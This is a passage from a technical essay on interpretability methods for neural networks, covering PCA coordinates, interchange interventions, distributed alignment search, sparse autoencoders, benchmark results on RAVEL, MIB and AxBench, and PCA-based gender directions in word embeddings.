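*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 journal version of Geiger and colleagues' work, contains a slip in its PCA formula that could mislead someone who implements it. It defines P as the matrix whose rows are the principal components but writes the coordinates as Pᵀh. They should be Ph, because each coordinate is the product of one row of P and the hidden state h. The same passage describes a k × n matrix with a column for each of k inputs, but a matrix of that shape has k rows, so each input should have a row.

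In the example, P has rows (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. For the centred state (4, 2), the correct coordinates are

P(4, 2) = (6, −2)/√2 ≈ (4.24, −1.41),

whereas the transpose gives

Pᵀ(4, 2) = (2, 6)/√2 ≈ (1.41, 4.24).

The first coordinate should have variance 18 across the four states, but using the transpose by mistake gives it variance 2. Here the mistake only swaps the two coordinates and flips a sign, because the components lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. If the components were (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the transpose would project the state onto (0.8, −0.6), which is not a component.

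The mistake is also easy to miss in a test. If the software had returned (1, −1)/√2 as the second component, which is equally valid, P would equal its own transpose and both formulas would agree. To catch the mistake, one can compare the variance of each coordinate with its eigenvalue. Checking that the map is reversible would not reveal it, because Pᵀ is as reversible as P.

The published formula also omits the mean. Subtracting μ keeps the map reversible, because PᵀP is the identity matrix and one can recover the hidden state as

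h = Pᵀc + μ.

Without centring, every state's coordinates shift by the same amount, Pμ, which is about (10.61, −3.54) in the example. The shift makes no difference when researchers replace one input's coordinate with another's, but it matters when they set a coordinate to zero. With centring, zero is the average value, and setting c₁ to zero turns (14, 7) into (11, 4). Without centring, it gives (3.5, −3.5), which is far from all four states.

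### Swapping a component between two inputs

An interchange intervention replaces a feature's value on one input (the base) with its value on another (the source), then runs the rest of the network. Many researchers call this activation patching, though some use that term more broadly. The new value is always one that the network produces for some input, whereas an arbitrary constant may not be. When the feature is a coordinate in a translated network, Geiger and colleagues call the operation a distributed interchange intervention. This operation translates the hidden state, replaces the coordinate, and translates the result back.

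A short formula does all three steps. Let h be the base's hidden state and h′ the source's. Put the chosen components into the rows of a matrix B and the remaining ones into the rows of C. Since the components together span the whole space,

h = μ + BᵀB(h − μ) + CᵀC(h − μ).

The middle term is the part of the state along the chosen components. Taking that part from the source gives

h_new = μ + BᵀB(h′ − μ) + CᵀC(h − μ).

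Subtracting the first equation from the second removes both the C term and the mean, leaving

h_new = h + BᵀB(h′ − h).

If B contains all the components, BᵀB is the identity matrix and the result is h′. If the two inputs have the same values along the chosen components, the swap changes nothing. Flipping the sign of a component has no effect, because it appears twice in BᵀB. Replacing the rows of B with other perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace also has no effect, so a swap of several components depends only on the subspace they span.

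In the example, if the base is (14, 7) and the source is (6, 3), then h′ − h = (−8, −4). This difference is the sum of (−6, −6) along the first component and (−2, 2) along the second.

| Components swapped | New state | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (14, 7) | 7 | yes |
| First | (8, 1) | 7 | yes |
| Second | (12, 9) | 3 | no |
| Both | (6, 3) | 3 | no |

Swapping the first component moves the state three times as far as swapping the second, but only swapping the second changes the answer. Swapping the first doesn't change the answer for any pair of inputs, because it moves both neurons by the same amount.

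A researcher can test a hypothesis about the network by writing it as a small algorithm and making the corresponding swap in both. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Suppose the algorithm stores whether the difference exceeds 5 in a variable D and then outputs D, so that swapping D always gives the source's answer. If D is matched to the second component, the outputs match for all 12 ordered pairs of different inputs. If D is matched to the first, the network always keeps the base's answer, which is the same as the source's in 4 of the 12 pairs. The accuracy is then 33%, even though the component has no effect on the output. It would be about 50% in a large sample with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" inputs, so a score should be compared with the score for no intervention.

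### When the rewriting stops being reversible

The translation needs d components, but a small sample yields fewer. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons, the sample has no variance in at least 3,097 dimensions. Some software returns no components for these dimensions, so P has fewer rows than columns and discards the part of a new input's hidden state that lies in them.

Adding perpendicular unit vectors that span the missing dimensions, as a full singular value decomposition does, makes P square and the translation reversible again. The sample has zero variance along these vectors, so the choice of vectors is arbitrary and there is no reason to interpret them individually. They never affect a swap between two inputs in the sample, but they can matter for new inputs, whose hidden states may differ in directions that the sample did not cover.

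Keeping only the top components also makes the translation irreversible, because states that differ only in the discarded components get the same description. In the example, (14, 7) and (12, 9) have the same first coordinate, 4.24, but the network answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Rebuilding the states from this coordinate keeps 90% of the variance, but it turns both into (13, 8) and the other two into (7, 2). The difference between the neurons, which decides the answer, is then exactly 5 in all four states, so the network would answer "no" to every input.

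Researchers can still study a few components without losing the rest, because the swap formula adds a change to the complete base state and leaves everything outside the chosen subspace unchanged.

### Learned rotations and sparse autoencoders

Distributed alignment search (DAS) changes the basis of the hidden states, as PCA does, but learns the rotation from interventions. Geiger and colleagues write the new coordinates of a hidden state h as Qᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with one subspace for each variable of a hypothesised algorithm and another for activity irrelevant to the behaviour.

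Training uses a base input and one or more source inputs. The researcher runs the algorithm and the network on the base input, but replaces a variable in the algorithm, and the matching subspace in the network, with their values from a source input. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, which is small when the network gives high probability to the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent adjusts Q to reduce this loss, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the four-state example, every direction within about 9 degrees of the second component gives the right answer for all 12 ordered pairs, so DAS would look for one of these directions.

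The original method requires the researcher to set the size of each subspace by manual search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size through a mask with values between 0 and 1.

A perfect alignment does not establish what a subspace represents. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments for equality between two objects and entailment between the meanings of two words. The entailment subspace split into representations of the individual words, but the equality subspace did not split in this way.

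A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two trained parts. The encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the features back into a hidden state. Training minimises, over many inputs,

|dec(enc(h)) − h| + λ‖enc(h)‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the sizes of the feature activations. Increasing λ makes the features sparser, usually at the cost of a larger error.

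Geiger and colleagues count an SAE as a bijective translation only if its reconstruction error is zero. They note that this never happens in practice, so an SAE gives an approximate description of the network. Even an SAE with zero error would be reversible only for feature lists that its encoder can produce. For example, an encoder could store the positive and negative parts of c₁ as two separate features. If a researcher sets both to 1, they decode to c₁ = 0, and encoding that state again gives two zeros, so the edit is lost.

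| Method | Fitted to | Number of features | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance of hidden states | d | With all d components |
| DAS | Results of interchange interventions | d, grouped into subspaces | Yes |
| SAE | Reconstruction and sparsity | Usually many more than d | Only with zero error |

Of the three methods, only DAS needs an algorithm that predicts the result of each swap, and only SAEs can give separate features to overlapping directions. Researchers have compared the three on benchmarks.

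### Reversible does not mean meaningful

Any rotation of a hidden state is reversible, so the theorem applies to a random rotation as well as to PCA. It therefore gives no reason to think that a principal component represents a concept. It guarantees only that the new description keeps all the information in the hidden state and that experiments on it are equivalent to experiments on the original network.

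The same system can even appear to follow different steps, depending on the translation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with four binary inputs. One circuit compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree. Another compares the first pair and computes the final answer from all four inputs in the same step. A bijective translation turns the second circuit into the first, because the second circuit's two middle values determine the result of comparing the second pair.

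*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) distinguishes whether a rewriting is exact from where it places a concept. Suppose two binary variables X₁ and X₂ each carry one concept. If we replace X₁ with a variable Y₁ that is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ, and keep X₂ as Y₂, we can still recover X₁ and X₂, but the first concept now depends on both new variables. Setting X₁ to 0 now means copying Y₂ into Y₁ instead of fixing one variable at a constant.

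Zaghw and colleagues also identify which changes are safe when each concept has its own block of variables. A researcher can apply any reversible change within a block and then reorder the variables, as long as the record of which variables belong to which concept is updated to match. They prove that only these changes preserve every possible match between blocks and concepts, though others may preserve a particular match. For a concept subspace made of several principal components, rotating the components among themselves is therefore harmless, but mixing them with components outside the subspace may not be.

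### The objection from nonlinear translations

Geiger and colleagues do not assume the linear representation hypothesis, so the definition of a bijective translation allows τ to be nonlinear. They argue that rotations should be enough if the hypothesis is correct, and that nonlinear translations will sometimes be necessary if it is not.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes a match between network and algorithm almost uninformative. They prove that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under four assumptions. There must be at most countably many inputs, as with text. Different inputs must produce different hidden states at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have a state that leads to it. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.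 A sufficiently complicated translation can then pass every interchange test, because each hidden state comes from only one input and the translation can map each edited state to one that produces the required output.

In the four-state example, a nonlinear translation can make an unused component seem important. One such translation keeps c₁ but replaces c₂ with a variable e, which equals c₂ when c₁ is positive and −c₂ when c₁ is negative. It is reversible because c₁ and e determine c₂. For the base (14, 7), c₁ is 4.24 and e is −1.41. Replacing only c₁ with the source's value, −4.24, and translating back gives c₂ = 1.41 and the hidden state (6, 3), which changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

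Swapping c₁ had no effect under PCA's translation. The network and the value of c₁ are the same in both descriptions, but the swap under PCA keeps c₂ fixed, while the swap under the nonlinear translation keeps e fixed and so reverses c₂. The nonlinear description fits an algorithm that answers "yes" when exactly one of c₁ and e is positive, and it passes every interchange test for that algorithm.

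Sutter, Minder and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable for the order of the names. A nonlinear translation reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights. Translations also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that could not do the task, though less accurately. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

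One reply is that a useful translation must work on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that a translation exists, and describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. Their learned translations worked on held-out sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the names were absent from the training data, so an ordinary split between training and test data is not a strict enough check. Geiger, Harding and Icard also emphasise generalisation and prediction. They connect the problem to an older debate in philosophy, in which "triviality arguments" persuaded many that a physical system does not perform a computation merely because its states can be mapped to the computation's states.

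Another reply is to allow only linear translations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear translations approached perfect accuracy only late in training, roughly following the model's own performance, while an eight-layer nonlinear translation was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot justify reading this as support for linear representations, though they find it tempting. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model. Researchers who allow only linear translations also assume part of what they want to find out, namely how the network stores its information.

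The restriction does not remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear translation can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. The paper proves that a suitable translation exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first of these directions, relative to the spread within each group. It also proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

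In one experiment, researchers trained a translation to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. This had a strong effect in Pythia-1b, even though English has no such rule. In another, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. They found a two-dimensional subspace where swaps changed the tens digit as expected, but removing it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed the subspace, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Both experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect on verbs but did not consistently align either feature.

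A rotation is harder to exploit because it reads and writes along the same direction. For a general linear translation, swapping one coordinate gives

h_new = h + w rᵀ(h′ − h),

where r is the direction along which the swap compares the two inputs and w is the direction in which it moves the base. The two can point different ways as long as rᵀw = 1. For a rotation, r and w must be equal.

A single direction can combine two components. In the example, the axis of neuron 2 lies halfway between the two components. The base (12, 9) and the source (6, 3) differ only along the first component, which the network doesn't use, so it answers "no" for both. Replacing only the base's value for neuron 2 with the source's gives (12, 3), where the neurons differ by 9, and the network answers "yes". The swap therefore changes the hidden state along the second component, which the network does use, even though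 the base and source don't differ along it. It also creates a hidden state that none of the four inputs produces.

PCA is less prone to this kind of overfitting than DAS because it computes its directions without using intervention results. But the researcher still chooses which components to test and report, which carries the same risk of chance findings as searching many layers.

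## Matching components to concepts and testing them

PCA ranks components by variance, so researchers still have to find out which of them, if any, carry a given concept. They can read the inputs with the highest and lowest coordinates on a component, correlate the coordinates with labels, train a probe on the coordinates, or train a mask on the results of interventions. Each method needs more supervision than the one before it, and only the mask accounts for whether the network uses a component.

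### Reading inputs with extreme coordinates

The simplest method is to sort the inputs by their coordinate along a component and look for what the inputs at each end have in common. This requires no labels and no concept chosen in advance. The two ends may have unrelated themes, so it is better to describe each one separately.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, labelled directions found by a method related to PCA. For each direction, they collected the 12 contexts with the largest coordinates and the 12 with the smallest. GPT-5-mini labelled each group, and the researchers validated its labels against those of graduate students. Both the model and the students could answer "no pattern" but rarely did. Perhaps nearly all the directions are meaningful, or perhaps people and language models can find a theme in almost any 12 texts. Repeating the procedure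 with random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

The inputs at the extremes can also be unrepresentative of the others. A component might have legal documents at one end, while its coordinate for ordinary text mostly reflects sentence length.

### Correlations and probes

A researcher who has labels for a concept can correlate them with the inputs' coordinates on each component, but some component may correlate with the labels by chance. Suppose 200 inputs have random labels. PCA finds up to 199 components, and each one's correlation with the labels has a standard deviation of about 1/√200 ≈ 0.07. The largest of the 199 correlations will typically be about 0.2 in absolute value, but it will disappear on new inputs.

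Looking at one component at a time can also miss a concept that is spread over several. On the inputs used for PCA, the coordinates along different components are uncorrelated, so a linear regression on k of them explains a share

r₁² + r₂² + … + r_k²

of the variance in the labels, where r₁ is the correlation with the first coordinate, and so on. Five components with correlations of only 0.4 together explain 5 × 0.16 = 80%.

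A probe uses all the coordinates together. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss and so pushes many of them to zero. They kept the components whose weights exceeded a threshold.

This penalty favours components with high variance. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 needs a tenth of the weight of one with a standard deviation of 1 to influence the classifier equally. This may be why Huang and colleagues found that the selected components overlapped heavily with the top ones, no matter how many they selected. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would remove the preference, but it would also amplify noise in the smallest components.

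A more basic limitation of correlations and probes is that a coordinate can predict a label without affecting the output. In the earlier four-state example, if the first two inputs are in French and the other two are in English, the first coordinate predicts the language perfectly, but swapping it never changes the network's answer.

### Masks trained on interventions

A mask assigns each component a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its coordinate comes from the source input instead of the base:

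cᵢ(new) = (1 − mᵢ)cᵢ(base) + mᵢcᵢ(source).

To train the mask, researchers run the rest of the network on the blended state and adjust the mask to make the required answer more likely. A temperature setting gradually pushes each mᵢ towards 0 or 1, so each component ends up either in the feature or outside it. An optional penalty limits how many components the mask selects. Researchers can train the same kind of mask on neurons or on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

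The researcher must specify the correct output for every pair of inputs, which requires a hypothesis about what the network computes. A mask with thousands of values can also overfit when there are few examples.

A mask also cannot rotate the components. Suppose one concept lies along u = (v₁ + v₂)/√2, halfway between two components, and a second lies along w = (v₁ − v₂)/√2. The base and source differ by 2 along u and not at all along w. Swapping only v₁ moves the state by 1 along u and by 1 along w, so it transfers half of the first concept and disturbs the second. Swapping both components transfers all of the first concept, but it also transfers the second when the inputs differ along w. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its own directions from interventions, can select u alone.

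### The RAVEL test

RAVEL is a benchmark that tests whether a method can find a feature for one attribute of an entity without also capturing its other attributes. The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. To test a proposed feature for "continent":

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value at the last token of "Tokyo".
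2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the feature's value at the last token of "Paris" with the recorded one. The model should now answer "Asia" instead of "Europe".
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French". If it answers "Japanese", the feature also carries language.

The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value, as in step 2. The Iso score is the share of swaps that leave another attribute at the base's value, as in step 3, averaged over the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

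Disentangle = (Cause + Iso)/2.

For example, suppose swapping the feature changes the continent correctly in 80 of 100 cases. In separate tests of 100 cases each, the country stays the same 50 times and the language 70 times. Cause is 80%, Iso is (50 + 70)/2 = 60%, and Disentangle, the average of Cause and Iso, is 70%.

Disentangle averages Cause and Iso, so a feature can score 50% without separating any attribute from the others. This happens when the feature has no effect on the model (Cause 0%, Iso 100%), or when it carries every attribute and the two entities differ in all of them (Cause 100%, Iso 0%). It therefore helps to look at Cause and Iso separately.

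### Results on Llama 2 7B

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on the language model Llama 2 7B, using entities and prompts for which it gave the right answer 94 to 97% of the time, depending on the type of entity. They read the residual stream at the entity's last token. The next table gives the Disentangle scores for entities not in the training data and for new prompts about familiar entities.

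| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole hidden state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA, components chosen by a probe | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE, features chosen by a probe | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask on neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Mask on neurons, also trained for Iso | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS, also trained for Iso | 60.1% | 65.6% |

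PCA did slightly worse than replacing the whole state. For most attributes, it scored highest with the largest set of components the researchers tried, which suggests it did little to separate the attributes. For the gender of new Nobel laureates, the chosen components had a Cause of 81% but an Iso of only 4%, so they carried gender along with nearly everything else about the person.

SAEs had the opposite problem with some attributes. When tested on new cities, swapping their feature for language left other attributes unchanged 92% of the time (Iso) but changed the language in only 5% of swaps (Cause). The adversarial probe is trained to find the subspace whose removal makes an attribute hardest to predict. Its continent subspace had an Iso of 89% and a Cause of 21%, even though ordinary linear probes at an earlier layer identified a new city's continent with 96% accuracy.

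Part of the shortfall may come from the model. Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, and so were latitude and longitude, so a perfect score may be impossible for these pairs.

These 2024 results do not isolate the effect of PCA, because the methods also differ in how they select components or neurons. A probe trained on labels selected the PCA components, while a mask trained on interventions selected the neurons. A better comparison would use the same selection method for both.

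### The same mask on different features

For the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of mask on neurons, principal components and SAE features, and compared the results with DAS and with swapping the whole hidden state. They scored each method by interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how well the model's behaviour under interventions matches that of a hypothesised algorithm.

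The tasks included three city attributes from RAVEL and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, ARC, has school science questions, and the other has questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt. For both sets, the algorithm finds the position of the correct choice and then retrieves its letter. The next table shows accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Task and variable | Whole state | Mask on neurons | Mask on PCA | Mask on SAE | DAS |
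|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 53% | 68% | 62% | 64% | 75% |
| City: country | 47% | 53% | 48% | 50% | 58% |
| City: language | 47% | 58% | 53% | 55% | 63% |
| ARC: answer letter | 68% | 85% | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| ARC: position | 47% | 69% | 72% | 55% | 74% |
| Colour question: answer letter | 77% | 86% | 65% | 80% | 94% |
| Colour question: position | 46% | 66% | 53% | 58% | 77% |
| Addition: carry the one | 35% | 47% | 37% | 38% | 54% |

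The mask on principal components beat the mask on neurons for only one of the eight variables, and the mask on SAE features never did. PCA did especially badly on the answer letter in the colour questions, where it scored lower than swapping the whole state, as it did in the two other models tested. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the scores were 22% for PCA, 35% for the whole state and 46% for neurons.

Mueller and colleagues suspect that the colour task had too few examples for PCA to find good components. The results on ARC support this explanation. ARC has the same four-choice format but 2,251 training questions, compared with 110 for the colour task (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*), and PCA roughly matched neurons there. PCA on so few questions yields far fewer components than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1 8B, and a mask limited to those components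 may not transfer some of the differences between two new inputs. This would explain how PCA could do worse than swapping everything.

The city task had 100,000 training examples, so a shortage of data does not explain why PCA scored five or six points below neurons in Llama-3.1 8B. In GPT-2, the two scored almost the same on a task about tracking names in a sentence.

### Newer methods on the same benchmark

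Researchers could try to improve on these results in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task. One team entered this part of the competition, with two extensions of DAS that add a nonlinear function during training. In Llama-3.1 8B, the simpler extension raised the average scores for continent, country and language to 84, 70 and 72%, which widened the lead over PCA to about 20 points. It did not improve on DAS for the carry in addition problems. Arad and colleagues call for more validation because of the earlier objection to nonlinear translations.

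Shafran and colleagues went further from PCA by dropping the idea that one set of directions should describe every hidden state. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), divides hidden-state space into regions. Each region has its own centre and a few directions along which states vary around it:

h ≈ μ_k + W_k z,

where μ_k is the centre of region k, the columns of W_k are its directions, and z holds the coordinates within the region. Like PCA, MFA learns these without concept labels. The researchers then trained a mask to select centres and directions for each variable.

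On the three city attributes in two models, MFA scored 7 to 16 points higher than PCA at the best layer. For example, it reached 85.7% for continent in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 70.0% for PCA and 84.2% for DAS. Results on the colour questions were mixed. For the position of the correct choice, MFA scored higher than PCA in Gemma-2 (80.2% vs. 77.9%) but lower in Llama-3.1 (70.5% vs. 74.3%). The scores for the other methods come from MIB, so small differences may not mean much.

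A further experiment suggests why PCA had trouble with cities. When the researchers let the mask use only the centres, Gemma-2's city scores barely changed, but its score on the colour questions fell from 80% to 39%. The model therefore seems to encode a city's continent, country and language mostly by which region the hidden state is in. Several clusters can belong to the same continent without lying along one shared direction, and if they do, a few principal components would not separate continents cleanly.

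### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested PCA on a wider range of concepts. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, with 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. To detect a concept, it projected hidden states onto a direction. To steer the model, it added a multiple of that direction to the hidden states as the model generated text.

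The detection score is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
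|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA, first component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

PCA did poorly partly because Wu and colleagues computed the first component from only the texts that contained the concept. This removes the difference between the classes from the covariance matrix, leaving the direction along which those texts vary most among themselves. But including the other texts made no significant difference, so the concept probably accounted for too little of the variance to determine the first component anyway. The component's arbitrary sign is another hazard, because reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

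Using labels to choose an SAE feature improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered slightly worse than PCA. Choosing a direction because it predicts a label well is therefore a poor way to find one that changes the output.

The selection method can greatly affect steering performance. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled SAE features with a different supervised procedure and came close to the performance of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in the original AxBench results. AxBench tested only the first principal component, so a later one might work better.

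### Why DAS does better

DAS has an advantage on RAVEL and MIB because it is trained to make swaps produce the required outputs, which is almost the same as what these benchmarks test. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods.

A mask on principal components is also trained with interventions, but it only selects among fixed directions. Comparing it with DAS therefore shows the benefit of learning the directions. A comparison with a mask on neurons shows whether PCA provides better directions than the original axes, and for most variables in MIB it did not.

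The problem is that individual components do not match the concepts well. The components can still contain information about the concepts, since DAS could find the same subspace after a change to PCA coordinates. The poor match is less surprising because many attributes varied at once in the hidden states used in the city experiments. The benchmarks are weaker evidence about PCA on a controlled dataset, where one concept accounts for most of the variance.

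### Using the answers to find a subspace

Another option is to compute the directions with supervision, but without training on interventions. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* to study how a language model infers a task from examples in its prompt. They used 34 relations, such as country to capital, and each prompt gave 12 examples of one relation followed by a new query.

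PCA uses the covariance of the hidden states with themselves. Tang and colleagues used their cross-covariance with a set of targets:

C = HᵀY/n,

where H has one hidden state per row, Y has the matching target vectors, and n is the number of prompts. Each target was the vector that the model uses to score the first token of the correct answer as a possible output. A singular value decomposition of C then gives directions in hidden-state space, ordered by how strongly they vary together with the targets.

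The difference between PCA and cross-covariance matters when the direction of largest variance is unrelated to the target. Suppose the hidden states have variance 9 along a topic direction and 1 along a relation direction, and their covariance with a single target is 0 along the topic direction and 0.8 along the relation direction. PCA ranks the topic direction first, while the cross-covariance identifies only the relation direction.

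In Llama-3-8B, 68 to 73 of the 4,096 directions were enough to account for 98% of the sum of the squared singular values at layer 30. The researchers tested these directions by running the model on a corrupted prompt, in which the examples no longer followed a consistent relation, and copying in part of the hidden state from the intact prompt.

| Part copied from the intact prompt | Accuracy | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
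|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole hidden state | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The intact prompt gave an accuracy of 66.0%, so the subspace recovered (60.5 − 40.0)/(66.0 − 40.0) = 78.8% of the loss.

The researchers also swapped the subspace between prompts that asked about different relations for the same entity. The model switched to the answer for the other relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% without a swap. Random subspaces of the same size (73 dimensions) gave 2.3%, and a subspace estimated from unrelated relations gave 3.3%. The random control is weak, because a random subspace of that size contains on average 1.8% of the squared difference between two states. None of the controls used the top 73 principal components, so they do not show how well plain PCA would have done.

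It is also unclear whether the subspace represents the relation or the answer itself. The targets come from the answer words, and layer 30 is near the end of the network, so copying the subspace could just transfer the word "Paris" to the output. Tang and colleagues support their interpretation by showing that states in the subspace clustered by relation and not by prompt format. But similarity between the answers could also explain this clustering, since the answers within a relation may all be capitals or all be languages.

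The other dimensions were sometimes useful too. In another experiment, the researchers started from a prompt without examples and added the change in hidden state that examples normally cause. Adding only the part of this change outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy when the change came from one example and 58% when it came from 12. Adding only the part inside gave 51% with one example and about 66% with four or more. The full prompt with 12 examples reached 75%.

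## Gender: components of differences between paired words

The usual way to find a gender direction with PCA comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). The study used 300-dimensional vectors from word2vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it, here in Google News articles. Unlike hidden states, these vectors are fixed, so "nurse" has the same vector in every sentence. The study therefore shows how PCA can find a concept, but not what a network does with the concept while it processes text.

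The researchers chose ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". Subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes much of what the two have in common. If only gender were left, all ten differences would point the same way, but they don't, partly because some words have other meanings (one can "man" a station or "grandfather" a regulation) and partly because any finite collection of text adds noise. The researchers used PCA to find the direction the differences share.

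After scaling each difference to length one, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the first component explained most of the variance, far more than any other. With only ten vectors, some component will explain more than the others by chance, so they also ran PCA on ten random unit vectors and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. For the random vectors, the share of variance declined gradually from one component to the next. The largest share would be about 14% by the formula for pure noise given earlier. This test is fairly easy to pass, because differences between real words do not point evenly in all directions. Differences between unrelated words would be a stricter comparison.

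### Centring each pair on its midpoint

The published algorithm does not subtract one overall mean, as ordinary PCA does. It centres each pair on its own midpoint. If a pair has vectors a and b, with midpoint m = (a + b)/2, the algorithm adds up

½(a − m)(a − m)ᵀ + ½(b − m)(b − m)ᵀ

over all the pairs and takes the top eigenvectors of the total, C. Write δ = a − b for the difference. Then a − m = δ/2 and b − m = −δ/2, so each of the two products equals δδᵀ/4. With n pairs,

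C = ¼(δ₁δ₁ᵀ + δ₂δ₂ᵀ + … + δₙδₙᵀ).

This is the matrix for PCA on the differences without centring, up to a scale factor that does not affect the eigenvectors. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, prove that this is equivalent to ordinary PCA on the 2n vectors δ/2 and −δ/2, since these already average to zero.

Centring the n differences themselves would be a mistake. If δ̄ is their average, then

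(δ₁δ₁ᵀ + … + δₙδₙᵀ)/n = (covariance of the differences) + δ̄δ̄ᵀ.

The last term contains what the pairs have in common, and centring removes it. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Without centring, the sum of the products has 18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first component is (1, 0), the direction the pairs share. Centring subtracts the average, (3, 0), and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first component is then (0, 1), the direction in which the pairs differ from each other. If all the differences were identical, centring would reduce them all to zero.

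The centred result also depends on the order of the words in each pair. Reversing the second pair turns (3, −1) into (−3, 1). The uncentred matrix stays the same, but the average becomes (0, 1), and centring now gives (1, 0). Researchers face the same choice when they run PCA on differences between honest and dishonest prompts.

*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) illustrates how easily the centred and uncentred versions get confused. It assumes that the differences average to zero across pairs, but uses the uncentred matrix. The formula is right despite the mistaken assumption, because differences that all run from the female word to the male one cannot average to zero if they share a gender direction. The first component explained about 48% of the variance, and the first five explained nearly 80%.

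### Using and removing the direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the axis from "he" to "she". The occupations nearest "she" included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those nearest "he" included "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher". The projections correlated at 0.51 with ratings by crowd workers in the United States of how stereotyped the occupations are.

The absolute cosine between the first principal component, g, and the vectors for 327 occupations averaged 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for a random direction in 300 dimensions. Gender therefore accounts for only a small part of most occupation vectors, although it accounts for a large part of others.

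To remove gender stereotypes, they changed the vectors in two steps. Neutralising applies to words that should have no gender, such as "nurse". It subtracts the part of the vector along g and rescales the rest to length one:

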